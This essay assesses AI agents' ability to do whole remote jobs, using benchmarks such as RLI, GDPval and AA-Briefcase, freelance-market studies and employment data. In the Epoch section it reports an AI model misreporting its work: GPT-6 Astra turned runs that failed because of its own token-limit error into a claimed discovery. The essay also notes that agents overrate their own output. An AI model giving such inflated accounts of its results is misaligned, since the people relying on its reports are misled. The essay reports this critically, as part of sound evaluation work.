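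CAIS also tried to calculate time horizons from the RLI results but couldn't, because success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, and a time horizon requires them to fall. Models still can't do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or play-testing a game in real time, but they take minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. Mertens and colleagues found a similarly flat curve in workers' ratings of written answers. Those answers were short, but RLI requires finished files, so the length of the answers can't fully explain the flat curves.

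### Growth compared with software horizons

The automation rate rose 6.3-fold in the nine months after launch, equivalent to doubling every 3.4 months. Kinniment and colleagues found a similar doubling time of 3.6 months for time horizons on TH2, but time horizons measure task length. The automation rate is a success rate, so it can't keep doubling because it can't exceed 100%.

Log-odds, the scale on which METR fits its curves, are a fairer way to compare the two rates of progress. On RLI, the best agent's log-odds of success rose by 2.0 in nine months, or 2.7 a year. On a software task of fixed length, they rise by about 1.2 a year if the time horizon doubles every four months and each doubling adds 0.4. On this scale, agents have improved about twice as fast on freelance projects as on METR's tasks, though from a much lower starting point.

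The estimate depends on a small number of successes. By a standard calculation, six successes out of 240 are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 5%, and 38 successes are compatible with a rate from 12% to 21%. After allowing for chance in both scores, the annual rise in log-odds is between about 1.5 and 3.8. The table projects forward from July 2026 using several of these annual rates.

| Source of the pace | Rise in log-odds per year | Half of RLI projects | Four-fifths of RLI projects |
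|---|---|---|---|
| RLI scores | 2.7 | March 2027 | September 2027 |
| RLI scores, slowest pace that chance allows | 1.5 | September 2027 | August 2028 |
| METR's software tasks | 1.2 | December 2027 | Early 2029 |
| Workers' ratings (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.4 | Mid-2030 | Early 2034 |

The first row is probably too optimistic because CAIS also gave the agents better conditions in 2026. The spending limit per project rose from $30 at launch to $50 in the July tests, or $150 for Fable 5. In July, agents also had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a desktop computer with over 30 professional applications. CAIS also added a second agent that reviews work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. CAIS did not publish scores for the launch models under these conditions, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from better models.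 But changes in the test can't easily explain the difference between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, because CAIS tested them together and only the budget differed.

If this pace holds, agents would complete most RLI projects before the end of 2027. That would be strong evidence for the ability Aschenbrenner forecast, and better evidence than a long horizon on software tasks, because clients could use the completed work. But this extrapolation assumes that the log-odds of completing a project keep rising steadily as agents go from completing a sixth of the projects to most of them, and the hardest projects may need abilities that the current trend doesn't reflect.

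A client who ran Fable 5 on every project and hired a freelancer after each failure would avoid freelancer fees on 15.8% of projects. Even if those projects were worth the average price of $633, this would save only about $100 per project attempted, so the client would come out ahead only if running and checking each attempt cost less than that. CAIS's limit was $150 per attempt, though many attempts would have cost less.

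### Why GDPval gives a higher figure

AI looked far more capable on GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of professional work, than on RLI. GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience completed the same tasks. Human raters judged Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's in about 47% of cases. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* compares this result with RLI's. In the same season, no agent completed more than 2.5% of RLI's projects.

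Part of the difference arises because a GDPval task is self-contained and comes with a detailed description, while an RLI project is a complete commission that often includes several files. If a project had five parts and a model did each as well as a professional 47% of the time, all five would pass in 2.3% of attempts, which is close to the RLI result. But this can't be the full explanation, because longer projects presumably have more parts and agents did no worse on them.

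The kind of work probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues accept that models are close to human level on tasks many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. Freelance work includes far more design, video, audio and 3D modelling, which require an agent to use specialist software and notice visual flaws.

The two tests may also differ in how detailed their instructions are. Windfall Trust suggests that models do well on GDPval because its instructions are so detailed, and that freelancers receive vaguer ones. Mazeika and colleagues checked that each RLI brief and its files contained enough information to do the job, so missing facts are unlikely to explain most failures. But even a complete brief can rely on professional standards that clients don't usually write down, such as what the prongs of a ring should look like.

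Both results can therefore be right. GDPval is evidence that AI can help with many separate pieces of an office job, and RLI is evidence that it usually can't complete a whole commissioned project outside software. The difference matters for forecasts of remote workers because an employee must also combine the pieces into finished work.

OpenAI has since developed an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. Without a starting score, this gain doesn't show how close the model is to a professional.

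High scores on both benchmarks would not prove the forecast. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, RLI and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on all three to come with real usefulness, but they judge the tasks too well-defined and self-contained to indicate that AI could automate a whole digital profession.

### Computer use and partial credit

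An agent that works like a remote employee has to operate ordinary software. Agents did this poorly in METR's 2025 study of other fields but have since improved considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the successor to the desktop benchmark in METR's study, and took roughly 40 minutes a task in OpenAI's simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 72.9%.

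An agent could average 73% by finishing 73% of its tasks perfectly and scoring zero on the rest, or by doing 73% of the work on every task and finishing none. An employer could delegate a lot to the first agent but very little to the second. When a task has many requirements, partial credit exaggerates how much work is finished. An agent that meets each of 20 independent requirements 90% of the time earns 90% in partial credit on average, but meets all 20 in only 12% of attempts.

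AA-Briefcase, a June 2026 benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives agents tasks from projects lasting several weeks. The agents must work from thousands of source files, including workplace chats, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

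Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that can be found only by combining information from several sources, and these errors take a lot of work to find. Fable 5's attempts cost over $31 each. Including failed attempts, each completely correct task cost more than $1,000 on average, not counting the time needed to identify the correct attempts.

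In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research, and scored the results against the standard Epoch expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues wrote that they would have rejected every piece, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it.

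In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was studying, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still crammed too much into its chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. The models did better on coding and data analysis, which have clearer goals.

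Epoch's average probably understates progress, because the group removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. Epoch is a small organisation judging its own kind of work, but its test is unusually close to what an employer wants to know.

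### What a job adds to its tasks

An employee who could do every task in a job description might still be bad at the job. An accounts clerk learns over several months which suppliers always send incorrect invoices. The clerk also remembers why the company agreed to an unusual payment in March, asks the sales team about a missing order, and notices in December that nobody has prepared for the audit. A benchmark would turn this work into a set of invoices with instructions that already include what the clerk learned about the suppliers.

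Several researchers think agents still lack this clerk's ability to learn on the job. When RLI launched, Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said in an interview that Futurism quotes that agents "don't have long-term memory storage and can't do continual learning from experiences." A language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so correcting an error doesn't train the model to avoid it later. An agent that began each project as a newcomer would need supervision for as long as the company used it.

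RLI can't test this argument, because its projects stand alone and none requires dealing with a client. METR's tasks also stand alone, so an agent could have a horizon of a month on such tasks and still be unable to learn a job. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick points out that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer, including dealing with other people.

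Coordination also affects an agent's value, because colleagues lose time dealing with bad work. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory, which found that 40% had received low-quality AI-generated work in the previous month. The survey's organisers estimated that an employer with 10,000 staff would lose $9 million a year, or $900 per person. The success rate of the person or agent that sent the work doesn't include these costs.

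One reason to expect agents to acquire these abilities is Aschenbrenner's idea that a model could learn a job by reading the company's records. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 can take in about a million tokens at once. Aschenbrenner equates 240,000 tokens with a working week, so a million is about four weeks of one person's thinking. A year would take about 12 million, so an agent in a long job needs some other form of memory. The simplest is a set of notes that the agent writes, searches and revises. Developers could also retrain a model periodically on records of its own work.

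Longer horizons would help too, because an agent that can pursue one goal for a month has already learned to keep track of decisions and recover from errors. A simple addition can also supply something that a model lacks. For example, CAIS found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, and that adding a separate agent to review it improved the results.

Agents have also become better at deciding what needs doing. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives about park and water projects that local governments would soon put out to tender. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments for the first issues, then proposed prices and a marketing plan. Mollick set the goal, and the plan doesn't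 show that the newsletter would attract customers, but the model worked out most of the intermediate steps.

Notes preserve facts better than they preserve skills. A clerk's sense that an invoice looks wrong may come from seeing thousands of invoices, and a written rule captures only some of that. AA-Briefcase tests part of the disputed ability by requiring agents to reconstruct a project's history from chats and emails. The best agent fully succeeded on 3% of tasks, which counts against the idea that access to a company's records is enough for onboarding. None of these benchmarks runs long enough to show what an agent could do after months in the job.

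Jobs differ in how much knowledge of a particular company they require. A freelancer who makes logos for a different client every week needs little, whereas a project manager needs a lot. Agents could therefore replace some freelancers well before they could replace permanent staff, so the first signs of replacement should appear on freelance marketplaces.

### Freelance work since ChatGPT

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA studied Upwork, the source of most RLI projects. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they followed 49,610 freelancers and about 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. In those categories, a freelancer's education, job history and client ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting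 who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

A 7% fall over more than three years is small for a market where clients can try an agent on a single project without dismissing anyone. The period ended before Fable 5 came out, and most models available then could complete only a few per cent of RLI's projects. The change in hiring may be more informative than the fall in demand, because it suggests clients use AI to make up for a freelancer's lack of skill, or no longer pay extra for skills that AI can imitate. The study can't show whether clients who stopped hiring gave the work to an AI, did it themselves with AI's help or no longer needed it.

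Upwork (2026) reports that new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell 13%. These figures imply that total spending on such work rose by about 65%, so cheaper production has expanded this category instead of eliminating it. Freelancers who did more complex work with AI earned 45% more than a year earlier, though some of them may already have had better-paying clients.

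OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, also reports that demand is shifting, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and need more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates work, because OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money from freelancers' contracts. Demand for people who can use AI can also rise even as demand for other freelancers falls.

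### Employment and company use

The best-known evidence of replacement in ordinary employment comes from young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that after ChatGPT's release, employment declined among early-career Americans in the most exposed occupations, but not among older workers or in less exposed occupations. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* reports that these patterns remain after adjusting for interest rates and remote work and after excluding technology companies, and that they became stronger in the nine months after the 2025 paper first appeared.

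The effect on total employment is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the sample in November 2022, so even if a tenth of them lost their jobs, total employment would fall by less than 1%. A research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) calls the overall difference between exposed and less exposed occupations modest. It also finds that employment trends correlate with AI use that automates work, but not with use that helps a person do it.

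That last result is the best evidence in the Stanford data that replacement is involved, though it is only a correlation. The timing makes it unlikely that drop-in remote workers caused the decline. The longest 50% horizon in METR's data was only a few minutes until mid-2024, so an employer could not have handed a junior employee's projects to an agent then. Chatbots may have let senior staff do small jobs they used to give to juniors, or companies may have hired fewer people because they expected AI to improve. Other changes in the same occupations could also have contributed.

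*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) links agents to hiring more directly. It combines 34.8 million American job advertisements with records of about two quadrillion tokens used through OpenRouter, a service that provides many AI models. It measures a public company's exposure to agents by how closely its share price moves with weekly use of agents across the economy. Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (roughly a company's typical distance from the average) had 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine.

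Tsyvinski also found that in the six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, which made agents considerably more capable, growth in advertisements was 4.7% lower at companies with one standard deviation more exposure. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and the estimate for senior jobs was statistically insignificant. Exposure to AI use in general had no significant relationship with advertisements once the study accounted for agents.

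These results suggest that agents affect hiring differently from chatbots, which supports the emphasis both 2027 forecasts place on agents. But share prices reflect investors' beliefs. If investors think agents threaten a company's business, its shares may fall when agent use rises, and the company may hire less because its sales prospects are worse, even if no agent does its employees' work. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the study found that the measure agrees with how often companies mention using AI in their filings and earnings calls. The study compares companies with each other, so it can't show whether total employment fell.

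Companies have also begun to cite AI as a reason for job cuts. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counted more than 100,000 such cuts in the first half of 2026. A company may blame AI rather than admit that it hired too many people, and the count misses companies that quietly leave jobs unfilled. The figure is therefore only weak evidence of what AI can do.

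AI use has spread much faster than its measurable effects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Yet most of the almost 6,000 executives in a recent survey reported little measurable impact on their firms, according to the Stanford economist Nick Bloom, who advises Upwork. Executives may miss gains that appear as better work or shorter hours. But they would notice if AI had replaced a large part of their staff, so drop-in remote workers weren't in wide use when the survey took place.

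### Aschenbrenner on integration

Aschenbrenner expected a lag like this. In Situational Awareness, he wrote that companies would have to do a lot of tedious work changing their software and procedures to benefit from intermediate systems. A drop-in remote worker would be much easier to adopt, since it could join a team as a person does. He thought models might improve faster than companies could make these changes, so the remote worker might arrive before companies were making full use of intermediate systems. The economic value of AI could then jump.

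Waiting to adopt agents can be sensible even for a company that expects them to transform its business. Suppose the company needs a year to rebuild a process around today's agents. If time horizons double every four months, the best agents' time horizon will be eight times as long when the company finishes, and some of the rebuilding will have been unnecessary.

Aschenbrenner's expectation of slow adoption makes his forecast harder to test before 2027 ends. Slow adoption in 2026 would normally be evidence that drop-in remote workers are not imminent, but he expects it whether or not they are. Rapid adoption would not prove him right either, because intermediate systems might just have become easier to use. Employment data therefore help little in telling whether drop-in remote workers are one year away or ten.

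The claim about ability, however, can be tested without waiting for companies to reorganise, as CAIS and Epoch AI do. A system that failed most RLI projects at the end of 2027 would not be the worker he described, even if companies had been slow to adopt it. Freelance clients also have very little to reorganise, so if agents could complete most commissions in a category at an acceptable quality and a lower price, demand for freelancers in that category should fall within months.

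Aschenbrenner's account can also be tested after such a system arrives. If the system needs no more integration than a new employee, companies should adopt it much faster than they adopted earlier AI systems. Slow adoption a year or two later could have legal or social causes. But in ordinary office work with few such barriers, slow adoption would suggest that the system was not drop-in, even if it passed every test of separate projects.
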